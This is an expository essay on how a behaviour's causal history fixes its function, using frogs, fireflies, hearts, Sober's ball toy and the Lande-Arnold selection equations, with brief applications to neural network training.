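# How the causal history of a behaviour fixes what task it serves

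## What it means for a behaviour to be for something

A frog shoots out its tongue at a passing fly, and biologists say it does so to catch food. Such a statement gives the function, or task, of a behaviour. Biologists and psychologists often make these statements, and people now make them about computer systems that learn. The statements seem odd because they appear to explain what the frog does now by a later meal that may never come. Since the 1970s, a number of philosophers have answered that the explanation lies in the past, and that a behaviour is for whatever outcome of earlier performances kept it in existence.

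### What sets off the snap

The frog example in this debate comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), in which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded the activity of single fibres in the optic nerve of the leopard frog, *Rana pipiens*. They reported that the frog picks its food by size and movement alone, so it leaps at almost anything the size of an insect or worm that moves in the right way, and starves to death among food that keeps still.

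To find out what the eye sends to the brain, the team faced each frog towards the inside of an aluminium hemisphere and slid small objects over the surface with a magnet held behind it. One group of fibres fired when a small dark object entered their patch of the visual field and moved about there. They did not fire when the straight edge of a large object crossed the patch, or when the lights went on or off. The team also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, and got no response. A fibre fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

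Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", but their recordings show only that the fibres respond to small, dark, sharp-edged objects moving against the background. A black disc on a magnet has all of these features, and so does a lead pellet. Later recordings in frogs and toads found no type of retinal cell that responds to prey alone. Philosophers have discussed the pellet case at length. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, writes that a stray pellet from an air gun may well set off the same internal state that a fly does, and that this state sends out the tongue.

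When a frog snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet, most people would say that it is trying to catch food and has failed, though "trying" need not mean that the frog has a plan. We can't tell from the trigger that catching food is the task, because if the task were to strike at small, dark, moving things, the frog would have succeeded. We can't tell from the movement either, since the tongue goes out just as it does for a fly. A complete description of the frog's nerves and muscles would fit both snaps equally well, and it would leave out the difference between a success and a failure.

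A *disposition* is a standing tendency to produce a certain behaviour in certain conditions, such as the frog's tendency to snap. The *trigger* is the feature of the immediate situation that sets the behaviour off. An *outcome* is anything the behaviour brings about. A single snap moves the air, uses energy, kills a fly and brings food to the stomach. The *success condition* is what must be true for a given snap to have achieved its task. Stating it requires picking one of the snap's outcomes, and nothing said so far gives a reason to pick one over another.

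Lettvin and colleagues wrote that the purpose of a frog's vision is to get it food and let it evade predators, however bright or dim the surroundings. They offered this in passing, as something any biologist would grant. They had no need to explain what makes it true, but the philosophers wanted to.

### Functions as selected effects

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the answer lies in why the thing is there at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the formula in Wright's wording of 1976, which comes to this. X has the function Z just in case

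1. Z results from X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

Wright meant the formula to cover artefacts as well as the parts of organisms. Applied to the frog, it gives the expected answer that snapping is for getting food, since snapping results in food and frogs snap because it does. The second clause is not circular, because it refers to the food that snapping provided in earlier generations, not to the meal that follows a given snap. Frogs fed by snapping bred, and their descendants inherited the disposition to snap.

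The formula has two well-known faults. A heart too damaged to pump does not result in pumping, so by the first clause pumping is not its function, and it becomes hard to say what is wrong with the heart. The second clause is too permissive. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip lets the current through and persists because it does so. By the formula, letting the current through is therefore the grip's function. Wright conceded the point and added a requirement that the consequence be some kind of benefit, which for living things means that it must be adaptive.

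Other philosophers dropped the first clause and made the second more precise by specifying the explanatory process. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The full definition, written for physiology, requires that items of the same type did this in the organism's ancestors and so added to those ancestors' inclusive fitness (roughly, the success of their genes through their own offspring and those of relatives), and that this contribution caused selection of the genotype that produces the item. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a broader definition that also covers learned behaviours, customs, words and tools, but it is much the same for organs and instincts. The function of an instinctive behaviour is something that earlier instances of it in the animal's ancestors did and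 that helped to spread the genes responsible for it.

What a trait is for is usually called its *selected-effect function*, the effect that explains why traits of that kind were selected. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of kidneys, whose function is to filter waste from the blood because filtering explains why selection favoured them.

The heart illustrates the definition. At every beat, a heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, and both effects are useful, since doctors listen to the sound for signs of disease. The definition distinguishes the two effects by their history, not by how regular or useful they are. Ancestral hearts that pumped blood kept animals alive long enough to breed, which is part of why hearts exist today. The thump accompanied the pumping but, as far as anyone knows, did not help those animals survive or breed. A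 heart is therefore defective if it thumps without moving blood, but not if it pumps well in silence.

The same appeal to history allows for defects, which Millikan regards as its main advantage over definitions based only on what a thing can do now. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its function, because the function comes from what earlier hearts did. Likewise, a mating display that attracts no mate is still for attracting one. A thing can have a function even if it usually fails to perform it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of sperm, nearly all of which die without fertilising anything. They are still for fertilising eggs, because the rare successes explain why there are still sperm.

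One objection is that William Harvey knew what hearts are for in the seventeenth century, some two hundred years before Darwin, so "function" can hardly mean "selected effect". Millikan replies that she was offering a theoretical definition, like the chemist's statement that water is H₂O, and not reporting what people mean by the word. People could identify water well enough before there was any chemistry. Neander thought this reply gave up too much, and defended the selected-effect account as an analysis of the concept biologists use, with their background theory filled in. The disagreement matters for the philosophy of language, but on either defence the frog's snap is for getting food.

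Robert Cummins proposed a rival notion, the *causal-role function*. A part's causal-role function is what it contributes to a capacity of the system that contains it, regardless of the part's history. Clouds, for example, have the function of making rain within the water cycle. Millikan objects that a part can have such a function only if it is able to make its contribution, so the notion does not fit a heart that cannot pump.

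### Tasks and representations

Many of the philosophers who developed the historical account wanted to use it to explain how a brain state can be about something outside the brain. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories in which what an internal state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the frog's visual system as the *producer* of an internal signal, and the motor mechanisms that send out the tongue as the signal's *consumer*.

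In Papineau's schema, a consumer responds to a signal R with behaviour B, and has the function of achieving some end E. R then represents C, the condition under which B brings about E. Papineau illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which look up at one alarm call, look down at another and run into trees at a third. Looking up is the appropriate response to an eagle, so the first call means that there is an eagle. It would still mean that even if monkeys often gave the call for clouds and aeroplanes.

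Much of the theory's appeal is that it allows thoughts to be mistaken. Because content depends on function, a cause that played no part in a signal's past successes does not become part of its content merely by setting it off. If a small fox in poor light makes someone think "cat", the thought is therefore false. If a state instead represented whatever caused it, the thought would be about foxes as well as cats, and it would be true. Every apparent mistake would be a correct report about a wider class of things.

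One can accept selected-effect functions without accepting the further claim of teleosemantics. Hearts, for example, have functions but represent nothing. Someone could hold that the frog's snap is for getting food while doubting that anything inside the frog represents food, or represents anything at all. Millikan and Neander agree closely about what functions are but disagree about what the frog's signal represents, which might be flies, food or only small dark moving things. Evidence about what stabilised a behaviour therefore bears directly on its task, but it bears on what the animal represents only given an additional, contested theory.

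### Training as a history

Processes other than natural selection can also give a behaviour a function. Papineau and Fred Dretske both accepted that learning can confer functions, and Justin Garson has argued that selection need not involve copying. It can be enough that some items last, and others do not, because of what they do. A *stabilising process* is any process that makes a disposition persist or spread because of the disposition's outcomes.

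Training is a candidate for a process that stabilises the behaviour of an artificial neural network. A network is a program whose output depends on a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. During training, other software runs the network on many examples and scores the results, either with a *loss*, which measures how far the output falls from a target, or with a *reward*, which is higher for better results. The software then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that should lower the loss or raise the reward. In the simplest method, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is a small step size. After many steps, the network has some dispositions and lacks others, largely because of the scores. Its behaviour then has a history of stabilisation, even though no population of networks had to breed and die to produce it.

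### Same flash, different task

Two firefly behaviours can look alike but serve different ends. A male of the genus *Photinus* flashes as he flies, and a perched female of his species answers after a characteristic delay. In June 1963, the entomologist James Lloyd was searching for *Photinus ignitus* females in Virginia by imitating the male's flash with a pocket flashlight. *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* (Lloyd 1965) reports that he received the right answer, a single flash after 5.5 seconds, but from an insect of another genus, *Photuris*, whose females eat other fireflies. Two years later in Florida, Lloyd watched a *Photuris* female answer twelve passing *Photinus* males in half an hour, then found her chewing on the last one.

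The match was close, but the Florida female's flash looked greener and brighter than usual, and she occasionally answered the male's first pulse as well as the second. Even with a perfect match, the two flashes would be for different things. The *Photinus* female's disposition to answer persisted because earlier answers led to mating, while the *Photuris* female's persisted, on the most plausible account, because earlier answers led to meals. Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, add that the prey also supply defensive chemicals that *Photuris* cannot make, and that these protect both the female and her eggs. If a male arrives and the *Photuris* female fails to catch him, her flash has not done what it is for, whereas a *Photinus* female's flash has done so if the male arrives and they mate.

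Watching what happens after the flash helps show what the flash is for, but we also need its history, because the male usually escapes. Maquitico and colleagues made 92 observations of hunting *Photuris* females in a Mexican forest, and nine ended with a capture. If the most common result determined what the flash is for, it would be for attracting males that then escape. The captures matter more, though they are rarer, because they fed the females whose descendants flash today.

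Two behaviours can have the same triggers and consist of the same movements but have different tasks if different outcomes stabilised them. Separate histories alone don't make the tasks different. If two populations of frogs evolved apart for a million years, and each kept snapping because snapping brought food, their snapping has the same task.

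## Finding the process that kept the behaviour going

To work out what a behaviour is for, we can start by asking why the disposition to produce it has lasted. The frog's disposition to snap has lasted because of natural selection. Now consider a child who has learned to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. Evolution may explain why children learn from smiles, but this child claps because of the smiles that followed earlier claps. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018) gives a definition that covers both cases, and he calls a task in this sense a *task function*.

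### Robust outcomes and stabilised outcomes

Shea's definition concerns an output F of a system S. The system may be an organism, a machine or a whole lineage. The output may be a movement, an action or the result of an action, such as winning £50 by potting a pool ball.

F is a *robust outcome function* of S if and only if

1. a range of different inputs lead S to produce F, and
2. S manages to produce F across a range of relevant external conditions.

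F is a *stabilised function* of S if and only if producing F has systematically made at least one of these contributions:

1. it contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce F,
2. it contributed, through learning, to S's disposition to produce F, or
3. where S is an organism, it contributed directly to S's persistence.

F is a *task function* of S if and only if

1. F is a robust outcome function of S, and
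2. either F is a stabilised function of S or someone intentionally designed S to produce F.

Shea illustrates robustness with a squirrel raiding a bird feeder. It crawls along a thin branch, slips in the wind, recovers, gets past the "squirrel-proof" collar and reaches the nuts. Shea excludes a ball that constantly shakes itself, even though it would reach the bottom of a rough crater from many starting points, because it shakes in the same way whatever its surroundings. The inputs must also count as different for the mechanism. A detector set for 20°C that also responds at 19.5°C has one kind of input, whereas a detector that responds to warmth and to rising light has two. Shea doesn't require varied movements, so even a stereotyped action like the frog's snap can qualify if it meets both conditions.

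Robustness alone does not separate success from failure. Shea imagines a small machine, assembled by accident, that runs along a line and always stops at a point T, returning there if something pushes it away. If a random event changes an internal setting, the machine may stop just as reliably somewhere else. We can't tell from its workings whether it has gone wrong or has a new destination. But if there is a power source at T, and the machine is still running because it has recharged there, Shea counts stopping elsewhere as a failure. Calling it a failure does not imply that it is bad. In a reply to reviewers of the book, Shea (2021) points out that stabbing someone in the heart can be a successful behaviour.

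Shea also requires robustness because he wants a notion of function that helps to explain behaviour by what goes on inside an animal, and he thinks such explanations are most useful when an animal reaches the same distant result in response to many different stimuli. He argues that robustness and stabilisation tend to occur together because selection can favour backup mechanisms that secure a useful outcome, and learning can supply new ways of reaching it. The internal mechanism then explains how the animal produces the outcome that its history explains.

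Millikan's definition has no robustness requirement, so some behaviours have functions in her sense but no task function in Shea's. Shea accepts this, since he is not trying to define biological function in general.

### Three ways to stabilise a behaviour

Natural selection stabilised the honeybee's dance, which directs other bees to flowers. Calder and Lee, in their review of Shea's book, explain that hives whose bees dance collect more nectar, which improves the hives' fitness. The outcome is also robust. Shea notes that bees use several kinds of input before they dance and reach the flowers despite obstacles and changes in the wind. His clause about evolutionary success also covers traits that have spread through only part of a population, and traits that people pass on culturally.

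Shea illustrates learning from feedback with a person in an experiment who learns to press the F key when one picture appears and the J key when another does. Correct presses earn points, which are converted into money. The disposition exists because earlier presses earned points, not because any ancestor of this person gained something by pressing F. This explanation doesn't require knowing why money works as a reward. Unpleasant feedback can also drive learning. A rat that has to swim in a tank learns to find a submerged platform because not finding it is unpleasant.

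A behaviour can also last because it keeps an individual alive. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of certain harmful chemicals, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. This often takes it away from the danger. Any bacterium we find tumbling today is there partly because its own earlier tumbles helped it survive. Moving away from harmful chemicals is therefore a stabilised function of that bacterium's behaviour, whatever happened to its ancestors.

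All three processes can favour the same outcome. A mountain chickadee returns to food it has hidden and can do so from many starting places. Finding the food has kept this bird alive and rewarded its learning, and finding hidden food also helped its ancestors breed.

Two words in the definition, "directly" and "systematically", limit what counts. When a macaque reaches for a grape and eats it, both moving its arm and getting the grape help to explain why it will reach again, but only getting the grape contributes directly. (Shea has a further rule for choosing between descriptions such as "fly" and "food" when both fit what the frog catches.) If a movement brings a benefit once by luck, with no systematic explanation, that benefit gives the movement no function.

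Artefacts can get their tasks from a designer's intention instead. An engineer could build a robot that finds its way to a power source from any starting point and uses the energy to blow itself up. No robot could learn this by being rewarded afterwards, and it would not help any robot to last. Blowing itself up is still the robot's task function, because the engineer designed it to do so and it does so robustly. Shea sets such cases aside when he asks where meaning comes from, because the engineer's intention is already a mental state about something. A designer's intention can also conflict with a stabilised function, as may happen when the makers of a computer system wanted one thing but its training rewarded another.

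### How learning recruits a cause

Fred Dretske's account of learning shows in more detail how past consequences can shape a present movement. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) distinguishes a *triggering cause*, the event that sets off an effect, from a *structuring cause*, whatever makes the trigger have that effect. For example, moving a computer mouse triggers the motion of the cursor. The hardware and the program are structuring causes, because without them, moving the mouse would not move the cursor.

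*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets out Dretske's conditions for an output to be an action. Internal states of type R must correlate with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce the output when it is in an R state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. At first, red pellets put the bird's visual system into a certain state, but that state does not lead to pecking. While exploring, the bird pecks at some red pellets and finds them good to eat. Learning then connects the visual state to pecking. From then on, the sight of a red pellet triggers a peck. The structuring cause of the peck is those earlier meals, because they explain why the visual state came to produce pecking.

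Dretske also held that the visual state thereby comes to represent red pellets. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued in *Indication and adaptation* that this attempt to derive representation from correlation and function fails.

Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could set up the same one. Someone builds a thermostat to have an internal state that goes with low temperature and turns on the heating. The flowers of the scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discussed, change colour at the height of summer. Dretske did not want to call either an agent, and the learning requirement excludes both. As Butlin says, that alone is not a satisfying defence of the requirement. The question matters less for an account of tasks, because something like a heart can have a task without being an agent.

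Butlin uses the same point against Dretske. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from labelled examples to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, some internal pattern came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and the training preserved the weights through which this pattern produced the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions. Butlin accepts that it has the function of classifying images but denies that it has goals, because it never learned to use one output to bring about a better situation later.

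Learning can give the same movement different tasks in two animals, as natural selection did with the matching flashes of two fireflies. Suppose two rats learn to press levers in ways an observer can't tell apart. The first rat learned because pressing brought food. The second, like a rat Shea mentions, learned because pressing sent an electric current to the reward centres of its brain. Provided that both outcomes are robust, the first rat's pressing is for getting food and the second's is for getting the current. If the wire breaks and a pellet drops by mistake, the second rat's press fails at its task even though the rat gets a meal.

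This difference would not show up in the rats' evolutionary history, because both rats inherited the same capacity to learn. Learning can also stabilise an outcome that does an animal no good, as it does in the second rat. Shea says that pressing for the current does not help this rat survive and is an evolutionary disadvantage, but is still a task function.

### How far back to look

Feathers show why it matters which part of a trait's history we use to identify its function. Some biologists think that feathers first spread because they kept animals warm, and that flight came later, while others think feathers were for flight from the start. If a trait's function depended only on why it was originally selected, we could not say that a swallow's feathers are for flying until we knew which group was right. If the warmth theory were correct, flying would not be one of their functions.

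Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that only fairly recent selection counts. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, quotes his definition in full. It treats a bird's feathers as members of a family of parts that organisms copy from one generation to the next. A feather has the function of doing F if

1. it belongs to such a family,
2. members of the family are components of real biological systems, such as birds,
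3. the members share some copied property, such as a shape,
4. one reason the members exist now is that past members succeeded under selection in the recent past, by adding to the fitness of the systems they belonged to, and
5. selection favoured them because they did F, by means of the copied property.

Suppose the warmth theory is right. Early feathers were for keeping warm, because animals with poorer insulation left fewer descendants. Once selection also began to favour feathers that worked well in flight, flying became a function too. If warmth later stopped making a difference in some lineage, its feathers would eventually stop being for warmth. Terrill and Shultz find in *On the multifunctionality of feathers and the evolution of birds* that any given feather does many things over its lifetime, so many feathers probably have several functions at once.

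A trait can also lose its last function. Selection once favoured the eyes of naked mole rats because they allowed sight, but it has not done so recently. On the modern-history theory, these eyes are no longer for seeing, which fits how biologists describe such remnants. If selection at any time in the past were enough to give a trait a function, the eyes would still be for seeing, and every naked mole rat would have defective eyes.

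Godfrey-Smith did not say exactly how recent the selection must be. Paul Griffiths, who defended a similar theory, suggested a period long enough for mutation to supply the variants that would let a trait degenerate if it contributed nothing to fitness. This could be a very long time for an organ. For a learned behaviour, Shea's "very modern history" may cover only the past few minutes of feedback.

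Schwartz objects that even an obviously useful trait may not have undergone recent selection of the right kind. Selection requires inherited differences that affect fitness, and a vital trait may no longer vary enough. Selection may also preserve a trait for some other effect. For example, chicks with feathers that are bad for flying may die of cold before they ever try to fly. Recent selection would then have preserved good flight feathers because they are warm.

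Biologists disabled a gene called *Syk* in mice to study its role in the development of certain immune cells, but most of the mice died before or soon after birth. The gene apparently had a more urgent role in the growth of blood vessels. Selection may therefore preserve the gene for its effect on blood vessels, even though it also matters to the immune system.

Godfrey-Smith accepted that if traits persist mainly through inertia, many statements about their functions are false. Schwartz thinks this standard is too strict, because biologists rarely have the evidence to rule out inertia, and proposes a weaker rule. A trait is for F if selection favoured it for doing F at some time, and if doing F has recently made an important contribution to survival and reproduction. Feathers are then for flying even if no bird has recently died because its feathers were poor, and the mole rat's eyes are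 still not for seeing. The lack of evidence is a less serious problem for learned behaviour, since an experimenter can record each reward and watch the disposition change.

### Survival as a standard of success

Of Shea's three processes, an individual's own survival is the easiest to doubt. It faces the same problem that the electrified grip raised for Wright's formula. A leaking gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it. Shea excludes such cases by limiting this part of his definition to organisms, which maintain a boundary, take in energy and continually rebuild themselves. But he also says that recharging gives his machine with the power source a task function, and that machine is not an organism. Taken strictly, his definition covers only another version of the machine, which has learned because recharging also fixes the setting that brings it back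 to T.

A deeper worry is that survival does not favour one behaviour over another. When a tumble saves a bacterium, it preserves all its other dispositions too. Natural selection, by contrast, makes tumbling more common than its alternatives, and learning strengthens the particular behaviour that earned the reward. Shea concedes this difference but replies that survival gives an animal time to learn, and that staying alive is the most basic way for an organism to keep producing any outcome. The word "directly" also keeps the clause from giving a function to every disposition that happened to survive.

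Justin Garson's theory is stricter. As Bourrat (2021) quotes it, a trait's function is the activity that led to the trait being copied or retained more than others *within a population*. A bacterium does not outlast rivals merely by staying alive, so its survival alone would not give its tumbling a function under Garson's theory.

Griffiths raised a different objection, that many behaviours harm the animals that perform them. Males of several small Australian marsupials put so much into a single mating season that they greatly increase their risk of death, and some male spiders mate with females that then eat them. Shea answers that any one of his three processes is enough to give a behaviour its function. The spider's approach to the female has its function because the same behaviour produced offspring in earlier generations. Other processes in the same spider have functions because they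 keep it alive, so an animal can have tasks that conflict.

In practice, a behaviour's function rarely depends on survival alone. Selection has almost certainly also favoured tumbling in *E. coli*, so tumbling would have the same function without the survival clause. The clause matters most for an organism with no ancestors.

### Whether the two conditions fit together

Sánchez argues in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history* that Shea's two conditions do not combine as they should. If every behaviour that selection has stabilised counts as robust, requiring robustness adds nothing. To show that the requirement does add something, Shea describes a plant that closes its flowers in the evening in response to falling temperature alone. Closing at night is an evolutionary function of the plant, but not a task function, because only one kind of input produces it. If the plant also responds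 to fading light, closing at night becomes a very simple task function.

Sánchez replies that this makes the history look unnecessary. The two plants differ in how they work now, and a botanist could discover the difference without knowing anything about their evolution. If the second plant warrants a richer kind of explanation because it has two ways of detecting evening, it is unclear what stabilisation contributes.

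Sánchez reports two replies from Shea. The first is that robustness and stabilisation are separate ideas but tend to occur together because laws of nature connect them. The second is that robustness is a matter of degree, with no sharp line between outcomes that have it and those that lack it. Neither reply satisfies Sánchez, who argues that a matter of degree can't mark the boundary Shea needs between behaviour that calls for this kind of explanation and behaviour that doesn't. Sánchez adds that even if selection produced every robust system, we could still establish that a system is robust without knowing how selection produced it.

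Sánchez is right about that, but we still need the history to know what the behaviour is for. If a mutation made the second plant close its flowers reliably at dawn, the plant would be as robust as before, and we could tell only from its past that it was closing them at the wrong time. The case for requiring robustness is weaker. On an unusually warm evening, the plant that relies on temperature leaves its flowers open and so fails to do what selection favoured, even though it has only one way of detecting the evening.

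## Separating the property that was selected for from properties that came with it

Even if we know that natural selection preserved a trait, we may not know which of its effects the trait is for. Hearts that pumped blood also thumped, so the two properties spread together. To say that hearts are for pumping and not for thumping, we have to separate the property that gave animals with hearts their advantage from the properties that came with it. In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober drew the distinction that most writers now use, and he explained it with a child's toy.

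### Small balls and green balls

The toy is a closed cylinder containing several stacked discs with gaps between them. The top disc has large holes, and each disc below has smaller holes than the one above it. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, describes the balls inside as large and red, medium-sized and yellow, or small and green. When someone holds the cylinder upright and shakes it, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones stop in the middle and the green ones fall to the bottom.

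All the balls at the bottom are small and green. In Sober's terms, there has been *selection of* small balls and *selection of* green balls, since both descriptions fit what ended up there. But there has been *selection for* smallness only, because the balls got through the holes by being small, and their colour made no difference.

According to Sober, there is selection for a trait in a population of organisms if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. Selection of a trait requires only that the trait spreads as a result of selection, whatever the reason. There was selection for pumping blood, but only selection of the heart's thumping sound, which spread because it came with the pumping.

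The toy also suggests a counterfactual test, which is to consider what would have happened if a ball had had only one of the two properties. A small red ball would have fallen to the bottom, and a large green one would have stayed at the top. This test is a good guide to causes, but it can mislead when something else would have produced the same effect. Suppose that a mammal's thick coat kept it warm, and that with a thinner coat it would have grown more fat and stayed just as warm. The mammal would have survived without the coat's warmth, even though that warmth is what kept it alive. Sober accepts that the counterfactual needs to be stated more carefully in cases with more than one sufficient cause.

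A useless or harmful trait can spread along with a useful one. A single gene may have two effects on the body, only one of which is an advantage. Two genes may also lie close together on a chromosome, so that offspring usually inherit both. Selection for one then makes the other more common too.

### Measuring direct and indirect selection

In the toy, size and colour always go together. Most traits in a natural population are only loosely correlated, so they can be separated by measurement alone. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to do this from the changes that selection produces within one generation. Their paper prompted many field studies, according to Svensson (2023) in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*.

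The method starts from the shift in each trait's average. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, illustrates such a shift with a shopper who picks the good apples from a grocer's stock, so that the average quality in the basket is higher than it was in the shop. If the good apples also tend to be redder, the basket will be redder than the stock as well, even if the shopper ignores colour. The shift in an average therefore measures selection of a trait. To find out what there was selection for, Lande and Arnold relate the shifts to the correlations between the traits:

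**S = Pβ**

Here **S** lists the observed change in each trait's average when individuals in the population before selection are weighted by survival or number of offspring. **P** is a table of how much each trait varies (its variance) and how far each pair of traits varies together (their covariance). **β** lists each trait's direct effect on relative fitness, which is an individual's fitness divided by the population's average. Each entry is the expected change in relative fitness when that trait increases by one unit and the other measured traits stay the same.

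Suppose a biologist measures leg length and ear length in a population of hares. Both traits are standardised, so that their units are standard deviations and their variances equal 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Long legs help a hare to escape from foxes, and long ears make no difference. Let **β** = (0.5, 0), which means that a hare whose legs are one standard deviation longer than average has a relative fitness 0.5 higher than a hare with average legs and the same ears. The shifts are then

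- legs: S₁ = (1 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0) = 0.5
- ears: S₂ = (0.8 × 0.5) + (1 × 0) = 0.4

The average ear length rises by 0.4 standard deviations because long-legged hares tend to have long ears. There has been selection of long ears, but not selection for them.

The biologist in the field knows **S** and **P** and has to work back to **β**. With two standardised traits and a correlation *r*, the solution is

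- β₁ = (S₁ − *r*S₂) / (1 − *r*²)
- β₂ = (S₂ − *r*S₁) / (1 − *r*²)

For the hares, β₁ = (0.5 − 0.32) / 0.36 = 0.5 and β₂ = (0.4 − 0.4) / 0.36 = 0. The calculation gives the right answer because some hares have long legs without long ears, and others have long ears without long legs. These hares make it possible to separate the effects of leg length and ear length, just as a small red ball would make it possible to separate the effects of size and colour in the toy.

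An indirect effect can outweigh a direct one. In one sample of insects, the survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes on average than the full sample, but among insects whose other measurements were the same, those with larger thoraxes were more likely to survive. Insects with a large thorax tended to have long wings, and long wings lowered survival. With a correlation of 0.8 between thorax size and wing length, and direct effects of −0.7 for wings and 0.5 for the thorax, the average thorax would shift by (0.8 × −0.7) + 0.5 = −0.06. Someone who looked only at this shift would conclude that selection slightly favoured small thoraxes.

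### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that the biologist has measured every trait that affects fitness and varies with the other measured traits. If someone measures only the hares' ears, **P** contains a single variance of 1, and the direct effect of ear length comes out as 0.4. The whole advantage of long legs then looks like selection for long ears, and the ear data would not reveal the mistake. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) compare this method with one based on the genetic covariance between a trait and fitness. That method does not need a complete list of traits, but it cannot distinguish direct selection on a trait from selection on something correlated with it.

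The missing cause can be part of the environment rather than another trait. If hares that grow up on good pasture have longer legs and more young, leg length may appear to raise fitness even though the pasture causes both.

Even in the best-known cases of selection, it may be unclear which effects of a gene made it spread. In polluted parts of Britain, dark peppered moths became common, and the usual explanation is that birds had trouble seeing them on dark surfaces. The geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out in The New York Review of Books that the caterpillars of the dark moths also survive slightly better, though they are not black. So the gene for dark wings may have some further effect that nobody has measured. Camouflage may still have been important, but we could not work out how much of the gene's spread it explains by measuring only the colour and survival of adult moths.

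The simple form of the equation also describes only steady trends, where more of a trait is better or worse. If hares with medium-length ears do best, the direct effect of ear length may be zero even though selection is removing hares with very short or very long ears. Lande and Arnold added squared terms to deal with such cases. These cases matter for functions, since a trait that selection has already shaped may persist mainly because animals that depart from the norm in either direction do badly. The measurements also cover only one episode of selection, so to conclude what a trait is for, we need some reason to think that earlier episodes were similar.

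### When two properties never come apart

Suppose the hares' legs and ears match perfectly, so that *r* = 1. Both averages shift by the same amount, say 0.5, and both lines of the equation reduce to β₁ + β₂ = 0.5. The direct effects could be 0.5 for legs and 0 for ears, the other way round, 0.25 for each, or even 3 and −2.5. The formulas for β₁ and β₂ both require dividing by 1 − *r*², which is now zero. Measuring more hares would not help, because their legs and ears would match too.

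The estimates become unreliable before the correlation reaches 1. At *r* = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the measured shift for ears changes the estimate of their direct effect by about 0.5, which is as large as the whole effect of legs in the original example. At *r* = 0.8, the same error changes it by less than 0.03.

When two properties always occur together in nature, an experimenter can separate them. Sober suggests asking how animals would fare if their hearts pumped silently, and how they would fare if their hearts thumped without moving blood. When two genes always occur together in the wild, biologists can disable the first in some laboratory animals, the second in others and both in a third group. Disabling both is useful because each gene may make up for the loss of the other, in which case disabling either one alone would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

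Knowing the mechanism can also settle the question. We can see that the holes in the toy's discs admit balls by size. We know that tissues need the oxygen that blood carries, and we know of no comparable need that the sound of a heart meets. In machine learning, a programmer can sometimes read the rule that assigns reward. Suppose an agent is trained to collect a coin that always lies at the far end of a game level. Its record of rewards fits "reach the coin" and "reach the end" equally well, but the rule mentions only the coin.

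These methods apply most directly to the present. When we use them to find out what a heart is for, we assume that pumping and thumping had much the same effects in our ancestors as they have now. That assumption is hardly in doubt for hearts, but it is much less safe for a behaviour in animals whose environment has changed. In that case, an experiment on living animals may show what selection favours today without showing what it favoured when the behaviour spread.

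### Can selection tell two properties apart?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that the theory of natural selection has no right to the distinction at all. Sober sets out their argument in steps, which for the heart go like this:

1. If there was selection for pumping and not for thumping, then certain counterfactuals must be true, such as that pumping would have spread without thumping if the two had come apart.
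2. These counterfactuals can be true only if natural selection is an agent with a mind, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.
5. So it is false that there was selection for pumping and not for thumping.

In an update for the paperback edition of their book, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agree that there is a fact about which trait caused an animal's success, and that scientists can discover it by experiment. If you want to know whether the whisky or the ice is making you drunk, you can try each without the other. They therefore reject many critics' reading of them as denying that we can ever distinguish a cause from something correlated with it. They object that natural selection, unlike scientists, can't run experiments or look inside an animal. On their view, it can only respond to correlations between traits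 and fitness, and two traits that always occur together are equally correlated with fitness. By contrast, when breeding animals for wool or milk also produces curly tails and floppy ears, we know which traits were wanted because we can ask the breeder.

Ned Block and Philip Kitcher replied that the distinction is causal. If a moth's dark colour helps it to survive and a correlated trait does not, there has been selection for the colour, and no further mechanism has to pick it out. The same is true of the toy. Nothing in its discs compares size with colour, and a green ball's colour is as well correlated with falling as its size is. The balls are still sorted by size, because a hole stops a ball that is too wide for it. The sorting doesn't depend on these correlations, although someone who knows only where the balls ended up has to rely on them.

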